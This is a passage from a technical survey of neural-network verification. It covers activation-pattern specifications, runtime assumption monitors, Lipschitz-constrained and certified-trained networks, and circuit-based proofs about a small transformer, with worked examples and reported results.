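3. List the neuron as "on" if the share is at least δ, list it as "off" if the share is at most 1 − δ, and otherwise leave it out.

At δ = 1, the pattern lists only the neurons that are in the same state for every training image of the class. At δ = 0.99, it also lists neurons that are in a different state for up to 1% of those images. Lowering δ therefore makes the pattern longer and harder for an image to match. The table shows how many MNIST test images match the patterns for 0 and 1.

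| δ | Zeros (of 980) | Other digits following the 0 pattern | Ones (of 1,135) | Other digits following the 1 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 |

A tolerance of 1% excludes far more than 1% of the images, because it applies to each neuron separately. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for 0 lists about 750 neurons, and an image fails to follow it if any one of them is in the wrong state. 79% of zeros follow the pattern. If every listed neuron had 1% of exceptions, spread at random, only about one in 2,000 would, so most of the neurons must have fewer exceptions, or the same unusual images must account for many of them.

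Geng and colleagues also check that no input can follow the patterns of two different classes. This is certain if a neuron is on in one pattern and off in the other. Otherwise, they use the solver Marabou to search for an input that follows both. At δ = 1, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits. An input can have only one highest-scoring label, so at most one of the ten patterns can guarantee its digit. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input can follow two patterns.

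The main proof concerns the digit 1 and a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern covers neurons throughout the network, so the solver, Marabou, can't skip the early layers, but it has far fewer cases to split. For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every possible image that follows the pattern as a 1. These images include 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, so the paper's headline figure of 84% covers only the digit 1. With the looser pattern at δ = 1, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine other digits, even when it considered only changes of at most 0.2 to a single image.

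The proof shows only that the network assigns the label 1 to images that follow the pattern, so the paper goes too far in calling the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless noise, and some of them may follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues also found test images that follow the pattern of one digit but have the official label of another. They argue that many of these official labels look wrong to a human, which may be true, but the proof can't show whether it is.

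A guarantee can also combine a pattern with an ordinary neighbourhood. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which changes of at most 0.05 could fool the network. When they considered only changed images that still followed the pattern for δ = 0.99, they proved all seven robust at 0.05 and six at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, using δ = 0.9 and a change of 0.12, they succeeded for three of seven images, but these proofs ruled out only one wrong label per image.

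These proofs don't make the network more robust. The images that fool it still exist, but they violate the pattern, so the specification excludes them. The result is useful only to someone who checks that an image matches the pattern before trusting its label.

### Shorter patterns cover more inputs

Many neurons in a counted pattern contribute nothing to the proof, and each of them excludes some inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no neuron can be dropped without breaking the proof. They compare three methods:

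- **Coarsen** drops neurons one at a time and restores any that the proof needs, much like the relaxation method in the previous section. It needs one verifier call for every neuron in the original pattern.
- **StochCoarsen** drops a random group of neurons at once. If the proof still holds, it continues from the shorter pattern.
- **OptAdvPrune** generates inputs that fool the network and keeps the neurons whose states on those inputs differ from the pattern. These neurons may be the ones that exclude the bad inputs. It calls the verifier only at the end.

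The results for the digit 0, starting from the pattern for δ = 0.99, show what each method gains.

| Method | Neurons in pattern | Verifier calls | Test zeros covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |

Removing about a third of the neurons raised coverage to nearly all of the test zeros. StochCoarsen achieved most of this improvement with less than a twentieth of the calls. The original pattern's coverage was 71.5%, compared with 79% in the 2022 paper, although both papers describe the same network and δ. Small differences between the methods may therefore not mean much.

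The patterns may not be strictly minimal, because the method kept a neuron whenever checking if the proof needed it took more than five minutes. The paper accepts two kinds of proof. The first covers every input that follows the pattern, and the second, which is easier, covers only those near a reference image. The coverage figures count every image that follows the pattern, so they are guarantees only if the proof was of the first kind.

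Geng and colleagues estimate that the shortest pattern for 0 covers a region about 10⁸ times the volume of the original. Because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, widening the range of each pixel by only 2.4% is enough to increase the volume by that factor.

Coverage is easier to interpret on ACAS Xu, where one can draw the region. Geng and colleagues consider a head-on encounter and the inputs for which the network advises a weak left turn. Starting from three reference points, they measured how much of this region each kind of specification covers:

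| Specification | Share of region covered |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of the three points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each point | 7.64% |
| One pattern common to the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern, shortened | 32.43% |

The increase from 4.23% to 32.43% is only partly due to patterns, since the last two rows also use much more data. With the same three points, a common pattern covers two and a half times as much of the region as the neighbourhoods do. Even the best pattern leaves two thirds of the region without a guarantee.

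For VGG-19, a large image classifier, Geng and colleagues could estimate patterns but not verify them. Each pattern covered about 40% of its class's training images. They then used two standard attacks to generate images that fooled the network, 100 for each original image, and none of these followed the pattern. This is encouraging, but an attacker who knew about the check could try to fool the network and reproduce the pattern at the same time.

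### A perception network for driving

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues apply a conditional guarantee to a network that Audi developed, which takes camera images and suggests the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

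A right bend couldn't be defined in pixels, so a second, small network was trained to recognise one. This "characterizer" takes the values in one of the main network's last layers as input and outputs yes or no. People label the training images, and the characterizer has to classify all of them correctly.

The verification problem then involves only that layer and what comes after it. The solver looks for a list of layer values for which the characterizer outputs "right bend" and the main network suggests steering far left. If none exists, the specification holds for every image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend.

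The proof is too hard if the layer can take any values at all. Bounds computed from every possible image would be sound, but most of those images look nothing like a road, and the solver returns counterexamples that no camera would produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore run the network on the training images and use the smallest and largest value of each neuron as its bounds. If one neuron's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes they always stay in that range.

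This box was often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. These limits capture some of the relationships between neurons that a box misses, and they are still quick to check.

With these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on a right bend, and they suspect the reason is a flaw in the network. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, they couldn't train a characterizer that did much better than chance, probably because the network's last layers keep only the information needed for steering. This limits the approach, because a condition on a late layer can only express what that layer still represents.

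The proof assumes that the layer values stay within the recorded ranges and that the characterizer is right. A program can check the ranges on every image, but it can't check the characterizer without knowing what the road really does.

Cheng and colleagues account statistically for the characterizer's errors. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaved safely on any training images that the characterizer missed. Because γ is a share of all images, it can be small even when the characterizer misses a large share of right bends. If 5% of images show right bends and γ is 1%, the guarantee holds with 99% probability, yet the characterizer misses one right bend in five.

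All the data came from one stretch of a German motorway, in various lanes and weather conditions. On a different road, the layer values might often fall outside their recorded ranges. The paper doesn't report how often that happens on new images.

### Checking the assumption while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks S on each input as it arrives. If S holds, the proof of S ⇒ B guarantees B for that input. Without the monitor, we would have to prove that S holds for every input the system will ever meet, which is the problem we started with.

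If S fails, the proof doesn't apply. The output may still be correct, but the system can't rely on it. Cheng and colleagues' monitor raises a warning that may also point to a gap in the training data. The system then needs a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the network, such as braking, switching to a simpler controller or alerting a driver. This fallback needs its own safety argument and has to be acceptable at the rate the monitor triggers it. For example, a system that used the proved pattern for the digit 1 as its monitor would reject 16% of ordinary 1s.

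The idea comes from conventional software. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that developers can't settle assumptions about an environment until they know what it is, so a program has to check them after deployment. They also verify the monitor, because software between the environment and the component may change the format of the data, and an alarm should correspond to a real violation.

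The proof adds less if the system can check B directly. In the Audi example, the characterizer's answer and the suggested direction are both available for every image, so a simple rule could reject any image where the answer is a right bend and the direction is far left. This would give the same protection without a proof. The proof does let engineers know before deployment that this combination can't occur while the layer values stay in range.

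A proof is more useful when no single output can show whether B holds. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it is pointing, and a controller steers using these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Whether one estimate is safe depends on where the aircraft already is and what happens next.

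The analysis models only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. This assumption allows every safe sequence of estimates, including those with harmless errors. For example, if the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, any estimate that makes the controller turn left is acceptable.

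Proving that TaxiNet always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use it as a monitor. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it uses a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. Even with 303 possible estimates, this version needed only 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. The same logic applies as for assumptions about a hidden layer, although this one concerns the network's outputs. The resulting guarantee also depends on how well the simplified model describes the aircraft's motion.

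Some assumptions, including the assumption that a characterizer is right, can't be checked with certainty. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses monitors to estimate the probability that each assumption holds, then combines these estimates into an overall confidence in the guarantee. The system gets a warning that reflects the uncertainty, but loses the proof for each input.

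### Conditions stated in human concepts

A characterizer needs labelled images for every new condition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP converts each image or piece of text into a list of 512 numbers, and an image and a caption that match get similar lists.

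Their method gives a meaning to statements such as "wheels are more strongly present than ears":

1. Write several captions that mention wheels, convert them with CLIP and average the results. This gives a direction that represents "wheels".
2. Fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the last hidden layer of the network under study to CLIP's numbers for the same images.
3. For a new image, apply the map to the network's hidden values. The smaller the angle between the result and the "wheels" direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

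A typical specification is "if the network predicts truck, wheels are stronger than ears". This is equivalent to "if ears are at least as strong as wheels, the network doesn't predict truck", which has the usual form S ⇒ B, where a condition on the hidden layer implies one on the output.

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier, with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Only one linear layer follows the hidden layer they used, and the proof doesn't involve the many earlier layers that process the image. The length of the mapped vector appears on both sides of the inequality that compares two angles, so it cancels. Each specification therefore becomes a linear program, which a solver can settle within seconds.

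The solver still needs limits on the hidden values, because without them it finds violations that correspond to no meaningful image. Mangal and colleagues use a box around the values recorded for a class, much as Cheng and colleagues do, and note that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic images exactly. A system that relied on such a proof would need a monitor to check that the hidden values stay inside the box.

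The proof's meaning also depends on how well the concept directions represent the concepts. "Wheels" refers to a direction in CLIP's numbers that tends to go with wheels. Mangal and colleagues tested these directions by checking how often the expected comparisons hold on real images. Most held consistently for trucks, but comparisons involving the concept "text" did not. They tried to prove only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images.

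The map between the two models also introduces error, because it captures only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers on test images. CLIP labeled one photograph of a plane correctly from the image itself, but the mapped values gave "ship", the same wrong label ResNet18 gave.

### Rules for a vision-language model

Prophecy, the rule-learning tool from the previous section, can also act as a monitor. It learns rules for correct and incorrect answers, then labels each new answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, depending on which kind of rule the hidden values satisfy more often. Labeling is quick because it needs no solver, but without a proof the labels are only predictions.

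The rules that Gopinath and colleagues learned for CLIP in 2025 are of this kind. CLIP labelled 98% of their images correctly, so they built a smaller set with a much higher share of errors, made up of 400 correct answers and 97 wrong ones. Every rule they report was right on all the training images it applied to.

The main rule for correct answers, with a precision of 67%, was uninformative on new images. The rule for wrong answers did little better. The published percentages imply that it applied to 11 images, only four of which CLIP had mislabelled, and that it missed 45 of the 49 errors. These rules are therefore weak statistical findings rather than guarantees about CLIP.

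A solver could in principle derive "CLIP labels this picture as a truck" from hidden values, because the claim is a condition on the output. A more powerful solver wouldn't be enough to prove "CLIP labels this picture correctly", because that also depends on what the picture shows. Someone would first have to write down what makes an image a picture of a truck.

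## Properties built into the network by design or training

The methods described so far start with an existing network and base the proof on whatever facts its weights happen to satisfy. Designers can also choose a useful fact in advance and build or train the network to satisfy it. If the construction guarantees the fact for every possible input, each output guarantee then takes only a short calculation. Researchers have most often used a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

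### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

Let F(x) be the vector of scores that a network gives to the classes. F has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Take an input whose margin is m and move it by a distance d. The score vector moves by at most Ld. For the label to change, a rival score has to catch up with the winning score, which means closing a gap of at least m. The shortest way to do this is for the winner to fall by m/2 and the rival to rise by m/2. By Pythagoras, that moves the score vector by √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. The label therefore cannot change as long as

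d < m / (√2·L).

With m = 1.2 and L = 3, this distance is about 0.28. At that distance the scores can move by 0.85, just enough for the top score to fall by 0.6 and the rival score to rise by 0.6.

The calculation fits the composition rule. A is the condition that the input lies within d of x, and S is the condition that the score vector lies within Ld of F(x). A ⇒ S follows from the Lipschitz constant for every x at once, and S ⇒ B follows from the margin. Each image then requires only one run of the network to find its margin.

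*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the corresponding result for other distance measures. If distance means the largest change to any single value, √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then move by the full Ld.

### Finding a small enough constant

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a simple upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. A weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so it contributes a factor of 1.

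This bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has constant 2, so the bound is 4. But the two layers together return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is tight only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Ten such pairs in a row would give a bound of about a million, while the true constant would still be 1, and the guaranteed distance would be about a million times too small.

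Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, but there are estimates in between that treat the layers jointly. Between any two inputs, the change in a ReLU's output is some fraction, from 0 to 1, of the change in its input. A joint estimate applies this condition to every neuron and searches for the smallest L that can be proved from the conditions and the weights together. In the two-layer example, this gives the true value of 1, even with ReLUs between the layers.

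The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, and it quickly becomes too large for deep networks. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, replace the large condition with smaller ones, layer by layer, on randomly chosen subspaces. They report better bounds and running times on datasets up to ImageNet. A condition that holds on the sampled subspaces can fail elsewhere, so a strict guarantee would require checking the full condition after training.

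### Layers that never increase distances

If every layer has constant 1, so does the whole network. The easiest way to do this is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, but the bound can still be loose. In the two-layer example, the first layer would multiply its two inputs by 1 and 0.25, and the second would multiply them by 0.25 and 1. The bound of 1 is valid, but together the layers shrink both inputs to a quarter, and the margin shrinks with them.

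Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve every distance. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to train with them. One adds a penalty to the training loss that is zero only when the matrix is orthogonal. Another trains unconstrained parameters and converts them into an orthogonal matrix with a formula such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. A third starts with orthogonal matrices and restricts every training step to the set of such matrices.

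A training penalty alone usually gives no guarantee. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalised a network for scaling distances by more than a factor of 0.032. After training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs of inputs still violated the limit, and the average factor was 0.081. The paper therefore presents its robustness results as measurements, not proofs.

A Lipschitz constant L of 1 is of little use if the margins are tiny, so the training loss has to reward margins larger than √2·L·ε, where ε is the distance to be certified. Large margins are also of little use if the constant is large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies the same image out to a distance of 0.24.

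The code that computes L must also be correct. A common algorithm, the power method, approaches the largest singular value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified distance is too large. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found exploitable flaws in the code of one certifier, GloRo. In a demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

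### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising any input never lowers the output. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the output of a monotone network f lies between f(l) and f(u). Running the network on l and u therefore gives the exact range of the output over all these inputs, however wide the intervals are. If the output should fall as some input rises, the designer reverses the sign of that input.

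Using ReLUs and allowing no negative weights guarantees monotonicity. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5x₂ is 0 at (0, 0) and 2.5 at (1, 1), so its output stays between 0 and 2.5 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. Ordinary interval arithmetic is also exact on such a network, because every neuron reaches its lowest value at the same corner of the input range. The earlier example h₁ − h₂ lacked this property because of its minus sign.

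ReLU networks without negative weights can only compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so they cannot represent an output that rises and then levels off. Adding neurons that compute min(0, z) lets them represent such outputs and keeps them monotone.

Monotonicity is harder to use for classification. Even if two class scores both rise with every input, their difference may rise or fall, so checking the lowest and highest corners of the input region no longer determines which score is higher throughout it. The method suits a single output with a known direction, such as a collision-risk score that should never fall as an intruder gets closer. It is of little use for photographs, where making a pixel brighter has no fixed meaning.

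If the output is monotone in only some inputs, the verifier can fix those at their worst-case bounds and search over the rest, which reduces the number of input dimensions it has to split.

### Training for fewer unstable neurons and sparser weights

Training can also be designed to make a network easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) started with adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered to fool it. They added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushed many of them towards zero, and then removed those below 0.001, leaving fewer variables in the verifier's equations. Finally, they replaced neurons that were on, or off, for less than 10% of the training images with fixed functions that need no case split.

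The table shows the results on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + weight penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| + replacement of neurons | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of two minutes each.

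Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty on instability. During training, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input. The penalty, −tanh(1 + l·u), is low when l and u have the same sign, which makes the neuron stable. Across three sizes of input change on MNIST, this made verification 4 to 13 times faster and reduced test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A stronger penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but reduced accuracy by one percentage point.

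For changes of 0.1, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 91.58% to 94.33%. Accuracy under attack stayed at 95.1%, so the network had become easier to verify without becoming noticeably more robust. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the proved share rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. The CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty was probably less robust than the one trained without it, even though the verifier could prove robustness for more images.

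A newer method doesn't need bounds during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, penalise the difference between each layer's values on an image and its values on a nearby image, chosen to make that difference as large as possible. On an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters, the α,β-CROWN verifier proved 46.3% of images robust to changes of up to 0.2, compared with 2.3% for the best of three other training methods. Test accuracy was 99.0%, against 99.1% to 99.3% for the others.

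That comparison probably overstates the advantage. One of the alternatives was Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty. When Liu and colleagues tested it on a small network, they proved only 3.9% of images at a change of 0.3. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.68% at the same setting, with an older verifier and what appears to be the same network design. They also used adversarial training and sparsity, which may explain the difference. With their own method alone, Liu and colleagues proved 47.4% at that setting. Combining the two methods raised the proved share to 88.5% on the larger network at a change of 0.2.

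Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region, whereas a Lipschitz constant applies to the whole network. Training makes stable neurons common near the training images, but the verifier still has to check which neurons are stable around each new image.

### Certified training

Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training loss. For each training image, it propagates a box of nearby inputs through the network, computes the worst scores the box allows, and adjusts the weights to improve them. It works with any ordinary architecture. Over the course of training, the weights change so that boxes lose little precision, which lets proofs that fail on most networks succeed on this one.

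Plain boxes work best for training, even though they give looser bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to smoothness: the loss from tighter bounds changes more erratically as the weights change, which makes training harder. Training on boxes alone greatly reduces accuracy, however, so recent methods combine the box loss with the loss on attacked images, using a single coefficient to balance the two.

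De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher network, which has the same design as the student but has had only adversarial training. The student learns to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer while keeping its own bounds tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which has the student match the teacher's output probabilities instead.

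A teacher network can resist attacks on many more images than a verifier can prove robust. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, De Palma's teacher labelled 73.3% of images correctly under attack, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of a sample of 500. The student did slightly worse under attack, at 70.7%, but the verifier proved robustness for 64.4%. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so the teacher's true robust accuracy lies between 1.2% and 73.3%.

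### How accurate the certified networks are

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change to the image alters the label. It is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieve the strongest image results among networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant. Their network has no convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

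The table compares results on CIFAR-10. SortNet is an existing 1-Lipschitz design. Like certified training, it measures distance by the largest change to any single value.

| Method | Built-in Lipschitz constant | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | yes | Euclidean distance 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, larger, with generated images | yes | Euclidean distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
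| SortNet | yes | 2/255 per value | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| CC-Dist | no | 2/255 per value | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| AD-CERT | no | 2/255 per value | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| SortNet | yes | 8/255 per value | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CC-Dist | no | 8/255 per value | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | no | 8/255 per value | 53.7% | 35.8% |

LipNeXt's figures are not comparable with those in the other rows, which allow every colour value to change at once by 2 or 8 levels out of 255. LipNeXt's limit is a Euclidean distance of 36/255, which allows a single value to change by 36 levels, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 of a level.

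Where the measure is the same, certified training is clearly ahead for small changes to the input, and SortNet is ahead for large ones. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255.

The approaches also differ in how much computation a proof takes. LipNeXt certifies an image with one run of the network, so network size is much less of an obstacle, and its largest version has 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, that version reached 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255. A separate version trained for distance 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. CC-Dist and AD-CERT use seven-layer networks and run branch and bound on each image, for up to ten minutes in De Palma's tests. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of 1/255 per value, CC-Dist reached 28.6% ordinary and 14.1% certified accuracy.

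### Transformers

Standard attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies values computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input. If three tokens are the single numbers t, 0 and −t, and all the trained weights are 1, a tiny change to the middle token changes that token's output by (1 + 2t²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

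Researchers can replace attention with a bounded operation or keep its inputs in a fixed range, but useful Lipschitz bounds have been hard to obtain. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower, but a bound that large gives no useful guarantee about the model's outputs.

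In vision, *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) improved on the best certified results for transformer-based designs by starting from a model that replaces attention with shifts. LipNeXt also borrows from transformer design without using attention. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee while treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the label predicted most often. Each label's share of the vote, suitably rescaled, has a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the amount of noise. But the system has to estimate these shares from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies only to the voting system, not to the original network.

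### The price of the constraint

*LiST* (2026) states the common objection that a rigid constraint on Lipschitz networks limits what they can express and so prevents the large margins that certification needs. For example, the absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each of the two weight matrices has constant √2, so scaling both down to 1 halves the output to |x|/2, even though the original function already satisfied the constraint.

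Other layer designs avoid this problem. A residual layer, which adds its input back to its output, can compute x − 2·max(0, x), which equals −|x|. LipNeXt uses the absolute value as its activation function. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on any closed and bounded set of inputs. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs.

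A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't rule out accurate labels. For any classifier with two classes, the score can be defined as the distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has constant 1 and gives the same labels as the original classifier. It also certifies each input out to the exact distance at which its label changes. The loss of accuracy under this constraint must therefore come from the difficulty of finding such a score by training.

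Wider networks and more training data reduce that difficulty. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width did not raise certified accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, adding generated training images without changing the network's size raised ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%.

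Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy, and the loss is greater when the guarantee covers larger input changes. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary accuracy of AD-CERT's student was 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a network that ignores changes of a given size must also ignore real differences that small.

### Specifications that these properties cannot express

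A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a network's outputs change, but it doesn't specify which outputs are correct. Every guarantee therefore starts from an input whose output we already know and extends a short distance around it. A specification such as "advise a right turn when an intruder is close on the left" applies to a whole region, so proving it means covering that region with certified neighbourhoods. With five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a certified distance of 0.1 everywhere, a grid of 12⁵ points (about 250,000) is enough. Images would require far too many points to check.

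The margin approaches zero near a decision boundary, and so does the certified distance. A controller that must switch sharply between actions will therefore have a band of inputs that this kind of guarantee doesn't cover. Monotonicity applies to large regions, but only when the specification concerns outputs that move in a known direction as an input increases.

Other specifications can be turned into a training loss. The requirement that an output y be at most 3 becomes a penalty of max(0, y − 3), and further rules translate "and", "or" and "implies". Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, explain why this often works poorly. Some translations guarantee the specification only when the loss is exactly zero, which almost never happens in training. If "or" becomes a maximum, only the larger of its two parts affects the weights at each step.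 They cite an experiment in which a low loss did not reliably lead to good verifier results with any of the most popular translations.

Their own translation uses smooth sums, and they prove that its loss corresponds exactly to a degree of satisfaction. The proof covers specifications built from "and", "or" and "not", but not "for every input", so these networks still need a verifier after training.

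## Circuits and explanations of the computation as lemmas

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network arrives at its answer. They reverse-engineer the trained weights, looking for the components that perform a task and the algorithm those components carry out. An activation pattern records only which neurons are on, and a Lipschitz constant limits only how fast the outputs can change, so neither provides this explanation.

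Such an explanation can serve as an intermediate fact if someone can state it precisely enough to prove things about it. The proof then shows that the real network behaves almost exactly like the explained version, and that the explained version satisfies the specification.

### From a circuit to the whole network

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces its behaviour on a task. To run a circuit alone, researchers hold all the other components at constant values, often zero.

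Let fᵢ(x) be the full network's score for class i, and cᵢ(x) the circuit's score. Suppose we have proved two facts for every input x in a region A:

1. Each of the circuit's scores is within δ of the network's: |fᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x)| ≤ δ.
2. The circuit scores class k above every other class j by more than 2δ: cₖ(x) − cⱼ(x) > 2δ.

The network then chooses class k throughout A, because

fₖ(x) ≥ cₖ(x) − δ > cⱼ(x) + δ ≥ fⱼ(x).

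For example, let δ be 0.3 and let the circuit's two highest scores be 2.0 and 1.2. The network's score for the first class is at least 1.7 and its score for the second is at most 1.5, so the network also scores the first class higher. If the circuit's second score were 1.5, the network's scores could be 1.7 and 1.8, so the rule would not guarantee this order.

The margin has to exceed 2δ because the winning score may fall by δ while a rival's score rises by δ. If we can bound the sum of the fall and the rise directly, the margin only has to exceed that bound.

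Proving the second fact involves only the circuit, which may be much smaller than the network. Most of the difficulty is in proving the first fact, which involves both the circuit and the network. The rule also works for simplified networks that are not circuits, such as ones that merge similar neurons.

### A small transformer that finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. The network's task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

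The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. It represents each number, or token, as a vector of length 32. Its scores come from three paths:

- **The attention path** determines how much weight the head gives to each token in the sequence. These weights are positive and add up to 1.
- **The output path** determines how each token changes the scores of the 64 possible answers, in proportion to its weight.
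- **The direct path** adds a contribution from the last token alone, bypassing the head.

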